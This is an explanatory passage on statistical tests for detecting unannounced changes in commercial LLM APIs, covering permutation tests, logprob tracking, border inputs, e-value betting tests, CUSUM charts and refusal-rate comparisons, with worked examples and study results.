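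The auditor sees only samples of answers and cannot estimate the probability of every possible answer, because there are too many. Llama 3, for example, chooses from 128,256 tokens at each step, which allows about 10²⁵⁵ different answers of 50 tokens. The auditor instead calculates a test statistic, a single number that measures how far apart the two samples are, and then works out how large that number would be by chance.

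### How a permutation test works

Suppose an auditor asks the same question four times on Monday and four times on Friday. Monday's answers have 40, 42, 45 and 47 words, and Friday's have 51, 53, 56 and 60. The test statistic is the difference between the two averages, 43.5 and 55, which is 11.5 words.

If nothing changed between the two days, the labels "Monday" and "Friday" are arbitrary, and any four of the eight answers could equally well have been Monday's. There are 70 ways to choose four answers out of eight, and only two give a difference of at least 11.5 words, the real split and the reverse split that puts the short answers on Friday. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or about 0.03, and the auditor would reject the null hypothesis at the usual 5 percent threshold.

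With ten answers on each day there are 184,756 possible splits, but with hundreds there are too many to check, so software tries perhaps 1,000 random splits and counts how many give a statistic at least as large as the actual split does. If the test uses several prompts, the software shuffles answers only within each prompt.

A permutation test works with any statistic and assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, but it does assume that, without a change, every answer was equally likely to come on either date. Regular ups and downs during the week, like those in the physics scores of the GPT-4o snapshot, break this assumption. If all of Monday's answers came from a busy hour and all of Friday's from a quiet one, the test could reject the null hypothesis even though the provider had changed nothing. This is another reason to use the same timetable for every round.

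### Tests that compare text

Gao and colleagues wanted a statistic that works on whole answers. They measure the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both have the same token. "The capital is Paris" and "The city is Paris" match in three of four positions if each word is one token. This count is called a Hamming kernel, and the statistic built on it is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

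*MMD = average similarity within sample 1 + average similarity within sample 2 − 2 × average similarity between the samples*

If the model has not changed, two answers from different dates should be about as similar as two from the same date, and the MMD should be close to zero. A stricter kernel that counted only identical answers would not help much with a small sample, because two 50-token answers are rarely identical.

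In simulations, Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 short Wikipedia passages in five languages, sampling ten answers per passage at a temperature of 1. Their test detected quantization (rounding the weights to save memory) and watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern in the text) with a median power of 77.4 percent. It also detected light fine-tuning more than half the time, even when the researchers had trained the model on computer code and tested it on Wikipedia text. This suggests that a change made for one purpose often shows up in unrelated answers.

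The researchers then tested 31 commercial endpoints that served four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. They compared each endpoint with Meta's published weights, run at two common levels of precision, and an endpoint failed only if it differed from both. Eleven of the 31 failed, while fewer than one would be expected to fail by chance at the 1 percent threshold they used. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each test cost less than $1.

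These results show that 11 endpoints were not reproducing the published model, but they do not show that any endpoint had changed over time. An auditor can test an endpoint for change by comparing its current answers with its earlier ones. This also works for closed models such as GPT and Claude, whose weights are not public.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a later test that sends each prompt once to the API and 100 times to a trusted local copy of the model. Each answer is scored by how unlikely its tokens are under the local copy, and the API's answer is then ranked among the 100 local ones. If the models are the same, the ranks should spread evenly from lowest to highest. A provider would find the test hard to spot because the prompts are ordinary user questions and each is sent to the API only once. On these questions,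 the test detected 4-bit quantization more often than MMD did, but neither could reliably detect 8-bit versions of Google's Gemma or Mistral's 7B model. The test cannot be used on closed models because it requires a local copy.

Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, measure features of generated text such as sentiment and variety of vocabulary. They compare two samples on each feature with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the samples' cumulative distributions. They could tell language models apart this way, and a shift in a named feature gives the auditor some idea of what has changed. However, the method needs a lot of text. They generated 2,000 fictional reviews for each OpenAI model in the study, as well as news stories and tweets.

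*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a much cheaper test for relays, services that resell access to other companies' models. It uses five prompts that ask for a choice from a short list, such as a letter, number or color. Models differ in how often they choose each answer, so the counts form a fingerprint. The auditor sends each prompt 50 times, compares the counts with a stored reference using a chi-squared test, and combines the five p-values into one. Across 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the test clearly distinguished honest service from substitution, even when both models belonged to the same family. For the four models whose costs the researchers calculated, a check cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents.

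### Testing every few hours

Frequent testing produces more false alarms. An auditor who tested one unchanged endpoint every hour at the 5 percent threshold would expect about 438 false alarms a year.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system that accumulates evidence of change over repeated tests. Every few hours, it sends 800 short requests, converts each answer into a list of numbers representing its content, and uses a permutation test to compare the results with a baseline. It then converts the p-values into e-values. An e-value works like the payout from a fair one-dollar bet, which averages no more than a dollar if nothing has changed. Someone who starts with a dollar and keeps reinvesting the payouts from fair bets has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching $20. An auditor can therefore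 keep testing indefinitely and raise the alarm at $20. An unrepresentative baseline remains a risk because every later comparison uses it.

In trials on a model the researchers hosted themselves, Stability Monitor detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and quantization at the first check after each change. It needed 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. On commercial services, it found no change in Kimi K2 at Moonshot, the model's developer, but raised an alarm at nearly every check of the same model at the host DeepInfra in November 2025. An auditor can learn very little from one more alarm on an endpoint like DeepInfra's, because it has no stable baseline.

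### Logprob tracking

An auditor who sees only a model's text needs many answers to notice a small change, such as a fall from 60 to 58 percent in how often answers start with "Hello". Logprobs show such a shift far more directly, because the API reports the probabilities behind the model's choice of words. Logprob tracking, a method from Chauvin and colleagues, relies on this.

The auditor sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token of output. The API returns that token with the logprobs of the most likely candidates, between 5 and 20 of them depending on the provider. These vary slightly between identical requests, for the reasons that make answers vary at temperature zero, so the auditor repeats the request and averages each token's logprob. If a token is missing from one response's list, the auditor gives it the lowest logprob on that list. With *k* different tokens, and average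 logprobs *aᵢ* in the first sample and *bᵢ* in the second, the test statistic is:

*S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₖ − bₖ|)/k*

If three tokens had averages of −0.50, −2.00 and −3.00 before and −0.56, −1.90 and −3.05 after, *S* would be (0.06 + 0.10 + 0.05)/3 = 0.07. A permutation test shows whether that is unusual. The auditor shuffles the responses between the two samples, calculates *S* again, and repeats this many times:

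*p = number of shuffles with S at least as large as the real one / number of shuffles*

A one-letter prompt is enough to detect a change because fine-tuning and quantization usually alter weights throughout the model, and those weights help determine the response to any prompt. When Chauvin and colleagues compared 16 prompts, the longest, at about 33 tokens, did only about one percentage point better than "x".

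The researchers built a benchmark called TinyChange to measure how small a change logprob tracking can detect. It makes 58 altered versions of an open model, some barely different from the original. The alterations include fine-tuning on 1 to 512 examples, deleting some weights, and adding random noise to the weights. The researchers applied the benchmark to five models with up to 8 billion weights and compared logprob tracking with Model Equality Testing and with a test of accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions.

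Each score is an AUC, the chance that comparing the original model with an altered one gives a higher test statistic than comparing the original with itself. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect test 1.

| Method | What it compares | AUC (95 percent interval) | Yearly cost of one pass an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | Logprobs of one token after "x" | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
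| Algebra questions | Accuracy on 100 questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The intervals for logprob tracking and the algebra test overlap, so the evidence that logprob tracking detects more on average is modest, but the difference in cost is clear. Logprob tracking was also better with the smallest changes. It could reliably detect the deletion of about 0.1 percent of a model's weights, while the algebra test needed about 6 percent and Model Equality Testing about half of the weights. All three had difficulty detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources and changed the weights far less than ordinary fine-tuning on the same number of examples.

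The benchmark's AUCs come from comparisons with ten responses per side, but fourteen cents pays for one request an hour. At that price, an auditor would have to wait ten hours after a change to collect that many responses.

### What logprob tracking found on live services

Chauvin and colleagues sent "x" to 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They calculated *S* for each pair of neighboring 24-hour windows and used it, rather than the p-value, to decide when to report a change. *S* had to be at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average, to avoid repeated alarms from naturally erratic endpoints, and above 1.0, to ignore tiny shifts on very steady ones.

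This rule is strict. Logprobs are natural logarithms, so *S* = 1.0 means that the listed tokens' probabilities have typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. Fine-tuning on one example might be detectable in the laboratory but not trigger an alarm here. Slow drift could also go undetected, because each day would look much like the day before. Stability Monitor's fixed baseline is better suited to detecting it.

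The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Two of the 37 were on free endpoints whose paid versions showed the same change, so there may have been only 35 separate events. In total, the endpoints changed about 0.86 times per year of monitoring. There were no alarms at OpenAI, which is evidence against large shifts there but doesn't rule out smaller ones.

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models with open weights, partly because most of the endpoints served such models. If all the endpoints tracked at OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure served closed models, open models made up about 80 percent of the total. They would then have changed about 1.1 times a year, compared with 0.3 for closed models. The size of this gap is uncertain because only three of the suspected changes affected closed models. Still, published weights do not guarantee that a host will serve a model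 the same way from month to month.

The main weakness of the live run is that it had no ground truth. No provider confirmed a change, and the researchers could not inspect the services, so nobody knows how many of the 37 alarms were false or how many real changes the rule missed. The benchmark's AUC cannot provide either number, because it comes from much smaller models and a different decision rule.

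### Border inputs

Most endpoints do not return logprobs. For these, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), which needs only the first token of each answer. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are tied or nearly tied.

If two tokens have exactly the same score and a small update lowers one score by 0.01, the chance that the model picks the other token at a temperature of 1 rises from 50 to 50.25 percent. An auditor would need hundreds of thousands of answers to detect that change reliably. Lower temperatures magnify differences between scores, so at a temperature of 0.001 the same update raises the chance from 50 to 99.995 percent, and a few answers are enough to detect it.

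For two tokens, the information that one answer carries about a small change in their scores is:

*information per answer = p(1 − p)/T²*

Here *p* is the first token's probability and *T* is the temperature. If the tokens are tied, *p* stays at one half, and the information grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. If one token is clearly ahead, *p(1 − p)* shrinks much faster than *T²*, so the information approaches zero. A low temperature therefore makes border inputs extremely sensitive to model changes and ordinary prompts almost useless for detecting them. Chauvin and colleagues proved a general version of this result for any number of tokens.

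Exact ties, which in theory should almost never happen, are common in practice because computers round the scores and small variations in the computation can tip a near-tie either way.

The auditor looks for border inputs by sending very short prompts, usually one token long, up to three times each at the lowest temperature. Any prompt that produces more than one first token is a border input. Three tries reveal an exact two-way tie 75 percent of the time, since the chance of getting the same token all three times is 2 × (1/2)³, or 25 percent. More tries would miss fewer ties but use more requests on ordinary prompts. If one prompt in 50 is a border input, finding one takes about 199 requests with up to three tries per prompt and 227 with up to four.

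The auditor then picks five border inputs and sends each one 50 times to record how often each token appears. Every later check sends each input only three times. With so few answers, raising an alarm whenever a token appeared on one date but not on the other would often give false alarms. An unchanged input with a 50–50 split gives the same token three times in a quarter of checks, and with five such inputs there is a 76 percent chance that at least one will do so.

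Chauvin and colleagues instead used the total variation distance in their experiments, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each token's old and new shares of the answers. They averaged it over the five inputs. For an unchanged 50–50 input with three new answers, the distance averages 0.25. It rises to 0.5 if the model now always picks one of the two tokens, and to 1 if it always picks a token it never used before.

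On TinyChange, this time with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90, and a full check every hour cost $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing, adapted to a temperature of zero, reached 0.88 but cost $67. B3IT detected fine-tuning on a single example with an AUC of 0.87.

The researchers also looked for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, which covered 78 models and 34 providers. They found at least one on 73 percent of the endpoints after trying 1,000 prompts per endpoint, and on 76 percent after 2,000. They left out endpoints above a certain price, so these figures don't cover the most expensive models.

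Chauvin and colleagues had earlier monitored a smaller set of 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this rule. One of the changes matched an entry in the public changelog of the host Together AI, which had redirected the name of Mistral's 7B model to a different model with 14 billion weights. This shows that the method can detect a real replacement, although this one was announced. Two changes detected in a DeepSeek model at other hosts may reflect a similar replacement, and the causes of the other five are unknown.

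Border inputs have to be found separately for each model, because an input that works on one model is hardly more likely than any other to work on a different one. After a real change, an auditor using border inputs may therefore need to search for new ones, while Stability Monitor can keep using the same prompts.

### What an alarm means

An alarm is evidence that the outputs have changed, but the cause can be trivial. When Stability Monitor flagged a change at the host Parasail in December 2025, the company confirmed that it had switched to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. One of the 37 alarms from logprob tracking probably came from the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens. The probabilities stayed the same, but the tokens attached to them changed.

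Formatting can also mislead a test. Zhu and colleagues found that MMD flagged a Mistral model on Hugging Face's service every time, because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. That shifted every character by one position, so almost none matched in the comparison. After they restored the space, MMD flagged the model only 21 percent of the time.

Changes in settings can also make a model fail the test. Miao and colleagues kept the model the same and changed only its instructions or sampling settings. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69 percent of checks after each minor change, such as adding a neutral system prompt, but some equally minor changes often made other models fail. An auditor may well want to detect a new system prompt, but the test cannot distinguish it from a new model.

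An alarm does not mean that the system has become worse. Gao and colleagues compared the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between pairs of endpoints with the difference in their accuracy on programming tasks. The MMD accounted for only about 39 percent of the variation in that difference. Some pairs had a large MMD even though both endpoints failed nearly every task, because they failed in different ways.

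A harmful change may also cause no alarm. Suppose a provider adds a filter that blocks questions about abortion pills. Users who ask about the pills suddenly get refusals, but logprob tracking detects no change because its prompt, the letter "x", passes through the filter to the same model as before. The same could happen if a router began to send only medical questions to a weaker model. Chauvin and colleagues point out that a change in the length of answers might not affect the first token either.

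The absence of an alarm is even weaker evidence if the provider changes the model for only some requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines random substitution of this kind and other ways a provider could hide a cheaper model. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it concludes that software-only tests are unreliable when the substitution is subtle. Larger samples help when the two models differ clearly. When Miao and colleagues simulated an equal mixture of two models, their estimate of the share of substituted requests was typically off by 6 percentage points with 50 answers per prompt and by 3 points with 200.

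It therefore makes sense to use these tests alongside the regular panel. The auditor can run a cheap test every hour and, when it raises an alarm, run an extra round of the panel to see whether refusals, errors or opinions have changed. The regular rounds should continue even without alarms, since only the panel covers the topics that filters and routers treat differently. If the model has open weights, the auditor can also test it at another host. A change at only one host points to that company's hardware or software, although several hosts may replace a model at about the same time.

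### Which tests work on reasoning models?

The two cheapest methods depend on features that many current models lack. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues sent requests to 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, and only 164 (23 percent) returned logprobs. These included OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series, but GPT-4.1 itself is due to shut down in January 2027.

B3IT needs a very low temperature and a visible first token. The published method does not work on GPT-6 Astra, which has a fixed temperature and always reasons. Border inputs would lose nearly all of their advantage at a temperature of 1, because by the formula above, an answer to a tied prompt carries 10,000 times as much information at a temperature of 0.01 as at 1.

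Reasoning alone is less of an obstacle, provided the API shows it. Chauvin and colleagues turned the reasoning off on some endpoints, and on others they used its first word in place of the answer's first token. When they included the endpoints where they had to pay for some reasoning, the share of endpoints with border inputs rose only from 76 to 78 percent. The method failed on two Amazon endpoints serving OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, because the API hid the reasoning.

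| Test | Requests per check | Without logprobs | With a fixed temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 10 in the benchmark | Does not work | Works if the API returns logprobs |
| B3IT | 15 | Works | Works only if the temperature is very low |
| Model Equality Testing | 250 | Works | Works, but long reasoning makes it expensive |
| Stability Monitor | 800 | Works | Should work, since it only needs constant settings |
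| Relay test by Miao and colleagues | 250 | Works | Should work if the reference used the same setting |
| Rank-based uniformity test | 100, plus a local copy | Works | Works only for open models, with matching local settings |

The relay test has the best evidence on recent models. Miao and colleagues tested it on GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, among others, using only the text of the answers. They turned reasoning off where they could and otherwise set it to the lowest level. This keeps the test inexpensive, but it could miss a change that affects only long reasoning, which many of the tasks people give these models require.

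Testing at a higher reasoning level costs much more. The 250 answers for Model Equality Testing contain at most 12,500 tokens, which would cost 15 cents at $12 per million output tokens. If the model also wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning for each answer, the check would cost over $6.

The regular panel can provide some evidence about hidden reasoning without extra queries, if the auditor has logged the number of reasoning tokens for each answer. A permutation test works as well on these counts as on word counts. If a model suddenly used half as many reasoning tokens for the same questions with the same settings, that would be good evidence of a change, even if the answers still looked the same.

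## How can a change in one behaviour be told from chance?

The tests for silent changes can show that the served model has changed, but not whether it now refuses more questions about abortion. To find that out, the auditor has to compare its answers to questions on that topic, and a round often contains very few such answers.

### Two shifts on about ten pages each

Dai and colleagues present two unannounced changes as case studies from AI Watchman. On September 2, 2025, GPT-5 refused the pages "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", which raised its refusal rate on abortion from 0 in earlier rounds to 20 percent. Its answers cited "potentially dangerous procedural details" and "detailed medical instructions or dosages". GPT-4.1's refusal rate on the topic "Israel Global Image" rose from 20 percent on August 18 to 60 percent on September 1, while its rates on related topics stayed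 fairly stable. Dai and colleagues report no significance test for either change.

The paper does not give the number of pages on Israel, where refusals rose from 20 to 60 percent. The abortion topic has ten pages, since two pages made up 20 percent of it. The researchers collected ten pages per topic and then removed irrelevant ones, so refusals on Israel most likely rose from two pages to six, but a rise from one to three of five pages would give the same percentages. The August 18 round was also incomplete, with 2,650 of 3,774 entries, so the 20 percent may be based on fewer pages than the 60 percent.

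Fisher's exact test calculates how likely such differences are by chance. The two abortion rounds produced 20 answers, two of them refusals. If the date made no difference, every pair of answers was equally likely to be the refusals. Of the 190 possible pairs, 45 fall entirely within each round, so the chance of a split this uneven is 90/190, or 0.47. For Israel, 2 of 10 against 6 of 10 gives a p-value of 0.17. If the incomplete round had only one refusal in five pages, the p-value is 0.28. Neither change is statistically significant, but with so few answers the test would also miss most real changes.

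### Comparing each page with itself

Fisher's test treats the two rounds as if they contained different pages. Because AI Watchman has a fixed panel, a paired test suits it better. McNemar's test ignores every page that got the same result twice and counts only the switches. Suppose *b* pages switched from answer to refusal, and a smaller number, *c*, switched back. If nothing has changed, each switch is like a coin toss, and the p-value is the chance that *n* = *b* + *c* tosses would split at least this unevenly:

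*p = 2 × [C(n, b) + C(n, b + 1) + … + C(n, n)]/2ⁿ*

Here *C(n, k)* is the number of ways to choose *k* switches out of *n*.

Pairing results by page can make a large difference on a large panel. Suppose a model refuses 100 of 3,121 pages in one round and 120 in the next. An unpaired test gives a p-value of about 0.2. If the model began refusing 40 pages and stopped refusing 20 others, a paired test gives about 0.01.

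Pairing helps much less with only ten pages. GPT-5's two switches give a p-value of 0.5. GPT-4.1's refusals on Israel give 0.125 if four pages switched to refusal and none switched back. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six switches, all in the same direction, so with ten pages and one repeat, even a rise from zero to 50 percent (five switches) would not be significant.

The rest of the panel provides more evidence by showing how often pages switch in general. With GPT-5, only 62 of the 3,121 pages, or 2 percent, switched between refusal and answer. If those pages were scattered at random, a topic of ten pages would have a 1.6 percent chance of containing two or more. With GPT-4.1, 173 pages switched, and the chance of four or more in a topic that size is about 0.15 percent.

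These probabilities are weaker evidence than they seem, because Dai and colleagues did not pick abortion and Israel in advance from AI Watchman's 421 topics. If each topic had ten pages, about seven topics would contain two or more of GPT-5's switching pages by chance, while fewer than one would contain four or more of GPT-4.1's. The Israel shift is therefore harder to explain by chance than the abortion shift, provided that both rounds covered ten pages. Even this comparison probably understates the role of chance, because switching pages are likely to cluster in certain topics.

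### What the reruns establish

A week after GPT-5's rise, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on abortion reached 30 percent. Dai and colleagues then gave GPT-4.1 three pages about abortion and an unrelated control page, 100 times each. The table shows how often the model openly refused, with a 95 percent margin of error calculated from the counts.

| Page | Result in the regular rounds | Open refusals in 100 reruns | Margin of error |
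|---|---|---|---|
| History of abortion | Regularly refused | 100 | 96–100 |
| Abortion | Newly refused in September | 88 | 80–93 |
| Anti-abortion movements | Not refused | 75 | 66–82 |
| Skilled worker (control) | Not refused | 0 | 0–4 |

The reruns establish that GPT-4.1's refusals on abortion in September were not due to chance. They also show that a single answer can be misleading, since one answer had been enough to count "Anti-abortion movements" as a page that GPT-4.1 would repeat.

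The reruns cannot directly show a rise, because nobody had run the same pages 100 times in August. The regular rounds offer some indirect evidence. If GPT-4.1 had always refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 percent of the time, the chance of three rounds without a refusal would have been only 1.6 percent. That supports the paper's conclusion that abortion refusals "did likely increase". But the paper does not specify whether the reruns included AI Watchman's second attempt with a shortened text, and leaving it out could have raised the number of refusals. The reruns also did not cover GPT-5 or the Israel pages.

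The control is also weak. The "Skilled worker" page shows that GPT-4.1 was not refusing everything, but if the model had become moderately more likely to refuse in general, a page it never refuses might not have been affected. A long, uncontroversial page that GPT-4.1 refused about half the time would have been a more sensitive control.

Testing logprobs offers a partial cross-check. Chauvin and colleagues collected GPT-4.1's logprobs in August 2025 and found no change. This is some evidence against a large change to the model's weights, but not against a new filter for particular topics.

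### Why 200 answers can count as ten

Significance tests can also mislead when repeats of one question are counted as separate questions. Suppose an auditor asks a model for each of ten pages 20 times before an update and 20 times after it. After the update, the model refuses two of the pages every time and still never refuses the other eight. If each request is counted separately, refusals have risen from 0 of 200 to 40 of 200, and Fisher's test gives a probability of less than one in a trillion that this would happen by chance.

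That result holds for these ten pages but can't be generalized to abortion as a topic, because the 40 refusals come from only two pages. A test that treats each page's change as one observation and randomly flips the signs of the changes gives a p-value of 0.5.

A mixed-effects model can use every answer without treating repeats as new questions. For page *i*, with refusal probability *pᵢ*, it assumes:

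*log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) = a + uᵢ + (b + vᵢ)t*

Here *t* is 0 before the update and 1 after it, *a* sets the overall level, and *uᵢ* is the page's own tendency to draw refusals. The average change is *b*, and *vᵢ* is the difference between this page's change and the average. If the changes vary widely between pages, the margin of error around *b* is wide, however many repeats the auditor has. If the model leaves out *vᵢ*, the auditor will again be too confident in the result. With ten pages, the model can estimate only roughly how much the changes vary, so the simpler test on page-level changes is a useful check.

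### Many topics and many weeks

An auditor who tests one unchanging behavior every week at the 5 percent threshold has a 93 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95⁵²). Testing AI Watchman's 52 categories in a single round gives 2.6 expected false alarms. The paper's table of results lists 16 rounds for GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek in its two languages. Comparing each round with the one before, in every category, would take 624 tests and could produce up to 31 false alarms. (The real number would be lower, because exact tests on very few pages rarely reach the threshold.)

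The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 52 categories, a p-value has to be below about 0.001 to count as significant. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in a round below 5 percent, but it also misses many real changes.

Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict. The auditor accepts that some reported changes will be false but limits their average share to, for example, 10 percent. In the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the auditor sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest *k* for which:

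*p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k/m) × 0.10*

The auditor then reports the *k* categories with the smallest p-values. Suppose the four smallest of 52 p-values are 0.0004, 0.003, 0.005 and 0.02, and the rest are above 0.1. The limits for the first four are 0.0019, 0.0038, 0.0058 and 0.0077, so the auditor reports three changes. With the Bonferroni correction, the auditor would report only the first.

The procedure works when the tests are independent, and usually also when they tend to err in the same direction. AI Watchman's tests may do this because some pages belong to several topics. The procedure accounts for testing many topics in one round, but not for testing the same topic over many rounds.

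### Adding up small changes with a CUSUM chart

Comparing each round only with the last one wastes information when a small change persists. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the evidence instead. Let *z_t* be the number of standard errors by which round *t*'s refusal rate exceeds its normal level. The chart's value is:

*C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + z_t − k)*

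The auditor raises an alarm when *C_t* exceeds a limit, *h*. Subtracting *k* in every round pulls the sum back toward zero when the behaviour has not changed, and *k* is usually half the shift the auditor wants to detect. A second chart with the signs reversed detects falls.

With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, six rounds with scores of 0.8, 1.4, 1.1, 1.9, 1.2 and 1.7 would raise the chart's total to 0.3, 1.2, 1.8, 3.2, 3.9 and 5.1. The total passes *h* in the sixth round and triggers the alarm, although no single round was as much as two standard errors above normal.

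If the scores follow a normal distribution, this chart gives a false alarm about once in 930 rounds and detects a lasting shift of one standard error after about ten rounds. A rule applied to each round separately, with the same false alarm rate, would take about 52 rounds on average to detect the same shift. An auditor who ran one such chart for each of 52 categories would get a false alarm about every 18 rounds.

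A CUSUM chart needs an accurate normal level and standard error, which one or two early rounds cannot provide. Chauvin and colleagues name CUSUM as a possible alternative to their own rule for hourly logprobs. It would more easily detect slow drift, which their rule can miss.

### Betting against "no change"

A CUSUM chart limits how often false alarms happen, but an auditor who keeps it running will eventually get one. Anytime-valid tests limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the auditor looks and whenever they decide to stop. Stability Monitor does this with e-values, which work like payouts from fair bets, and the same method can test a single behaviour.

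The auditor starts with an imaginary dollar and goes through pairs of answers, one from before a suspected change and one from after it. Let *d* be 1 if the model refused only in the second answer, −1 if it refused only in the first, and 0 if both answers had the same result. After each pair, the auditor's wealth becomes:

*W_t = W_{t−1} × (1 + λd_t)*

The auditor chooses the stake *λ*, between 0 and 1, before seeing the pair. If refusals have not become more common, *d* averages zero or less, so no way of choosing the stakes makes money on average. If they have become more common, the wealth tends to grow, provided the stakes are not too large.

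Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5 percent when the alarm is set at $20. Suppose a thousand people each start with a dollar and play a fair game. Their expected average wealth is at most a dollar, so on any one day at most about 50 of them can have $20. If everyone who reaches $20 stops and keeps it, the expected average is still at most a dollar, because stopping does not make the game favorable. So at most about 50 players can ever reach $20.

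With a stake of 0.5, each new refusal multiplies the auditor's money by 1.5 and each reversal halves it. GPT-5's two new refusals on abortion pages would turn $1 into $2.25, and four new refusals on Israel would turn $1 into $5.06. Reaching $20 would take eight new refusals without a reversal. A stake of 0.9 would need only five, but the auditor would lose 90 percent of the money on a single reversal.

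A test that can be stopped at any time usually needs more answers to detect the same change than a test with a fixed sample size. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) notes that a test may detect a change too late, and it chooses stakes to reward early detection. *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing* (2026) adjusts the stakes to a hard deadline. Either approach could help an auditor who needs a result before an election.

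Each bet needs a fresh pair of answers, one from before the change and one from after, so the auditor has to collect a stock of baseline answers before the model changes. If the auditor compares every later round with the same single answer from the first round, one lucky answer at the start will be counted as new evidence again and again.

### The behavioral shift test

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, used betting to build a test for any behavior that software can score from 0 to 1, such as how toxic a text is. Their test sends each prompt to a baseline model and the current model, and scores both answers. If the scores are *s* and *s′*, the wealth changes by this factor:

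*(1 + f(s) − f(s′))/exp(ε)*

The function *f* is a small neural network trained only on earlier answers to learn which scores are more typical of the baseline model. It can therefore detect a change in the distribution of scores even when the average stays the same. Its values stay between −½ and ½, so the wealth cannot become negative.

The tolerance, *ε*, is the largest change that the auditor is willing to ignore. Richter and colleagues define the distance between two models as the largest average difference, *f(s) − f(s′)*, that any allowed network can produce. If that distance is at most *ε*, the top of the fraction averages at most 1 + *ε*, which is never more than exp(*ε*). The bet is then fair or unfavorable, so Ville's inequality applies.

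In the first experiment, the researchers set the tolerance to zero. They fine-tuned three open models, Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, on unsafe answers and saved ten versions of each during training. Perspective API, a commercial toxicity scorer, rated the models' continuations of prompts from a public dataset. With up to 2,000 prompts per test, the method detected even the Llama versions closest to the original almost 80 percent of the time, and it needed fewer prompts to detect versions that differed more. When the researchers compared each original model with itself, false alarms stayed below 5 percent.

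They then fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of unrelated tasks, and its average toxicity rose each time. To set a strict tolerance, they measured how far toxicity scores moved when they changed only Llama's sampling settings, and got 0.0038. At that tolerance, the test detected all five versions in every run of up to 4,000 prompts. As they raised the tolerance toward each version's estimated distance from the original, the test detected the versions less often.

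In a translation experiment, the tolerance was the difference between Llama 3 prompted with examples and Llama 3 prompted without them. The test compared Llama with Aya 23, a multilingual model, and detected the difference in nearly all of the 32 runs after only 100 prompts. This was an easy case because Aya translates much better, with an average translation score of 0.30 compared with Llama's 0.17.

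The tolerance is useful because a large enough sample will make even a trivial change significant, but choosing its value is hard. The researchers' distance estimates for two of the more heavily fine-tuned models kept rising with more data, so the same *ε* can mean different things at different sample sizes. The choice is simpler for a yes-or-no score such as refusal, where the distance is at most the change in the refusal rate and a tolerance of 0.02 corresponds to about two percentage points.

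Even so, the test can miss changes well above the tolerance. Suppose refusals rise from 2 to 7 percent of prompts, and each model's refusals are independent of the other's. With a tolerance of 0.02, the wealth would tend to shrink even with the best possible stakes, because dividing by exp(*ε*) reduces it more than the bets increase it. An auditor should therefore simulate the smallest change that matters before choosing a tolerance.

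Richter and colleagues also warn that the test is not designed for very isolated changes, such as a backdoor that a rare phrase activates. The test's results also depend on the scorer. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) cites evidence that Perspective API's scores change enough over time to alter how models rank. Rescoring the stored baseline answers along with the new ones guards against mistaking a change in the scorer for a change in the audited system.

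### Tests that choose questions or look for unexpected changes

Richter and colleagues left open whether an auditor could use fewer queries by choosing the most informative prompts. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to measuring one model's accuracy, using past results to predict which questions the model will answer correctly. If the auditor gives some questions only a tiny chance of selection, the stakes must be smaller to keep the test valid. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) covers audits that search for failures, where the auditor chooses each new question based on earlier answers and can stop at any time.

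A test that finds no significant change may simply have too little data. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) presents a method that lets an auditor conclude that a model has improved, that it has worsened, or that any change is smaller than a chosen tolerance, with a limit on the chance of a wrong decision. It uses an LLM judge to choose which pairs of answers from the old and new versions people should label. On two sets of questions, the method needed fewer human labels than the alternatives. The researchers designed it for accuracy, but an auditor could score refusals in the same way if both versions' answers are available.

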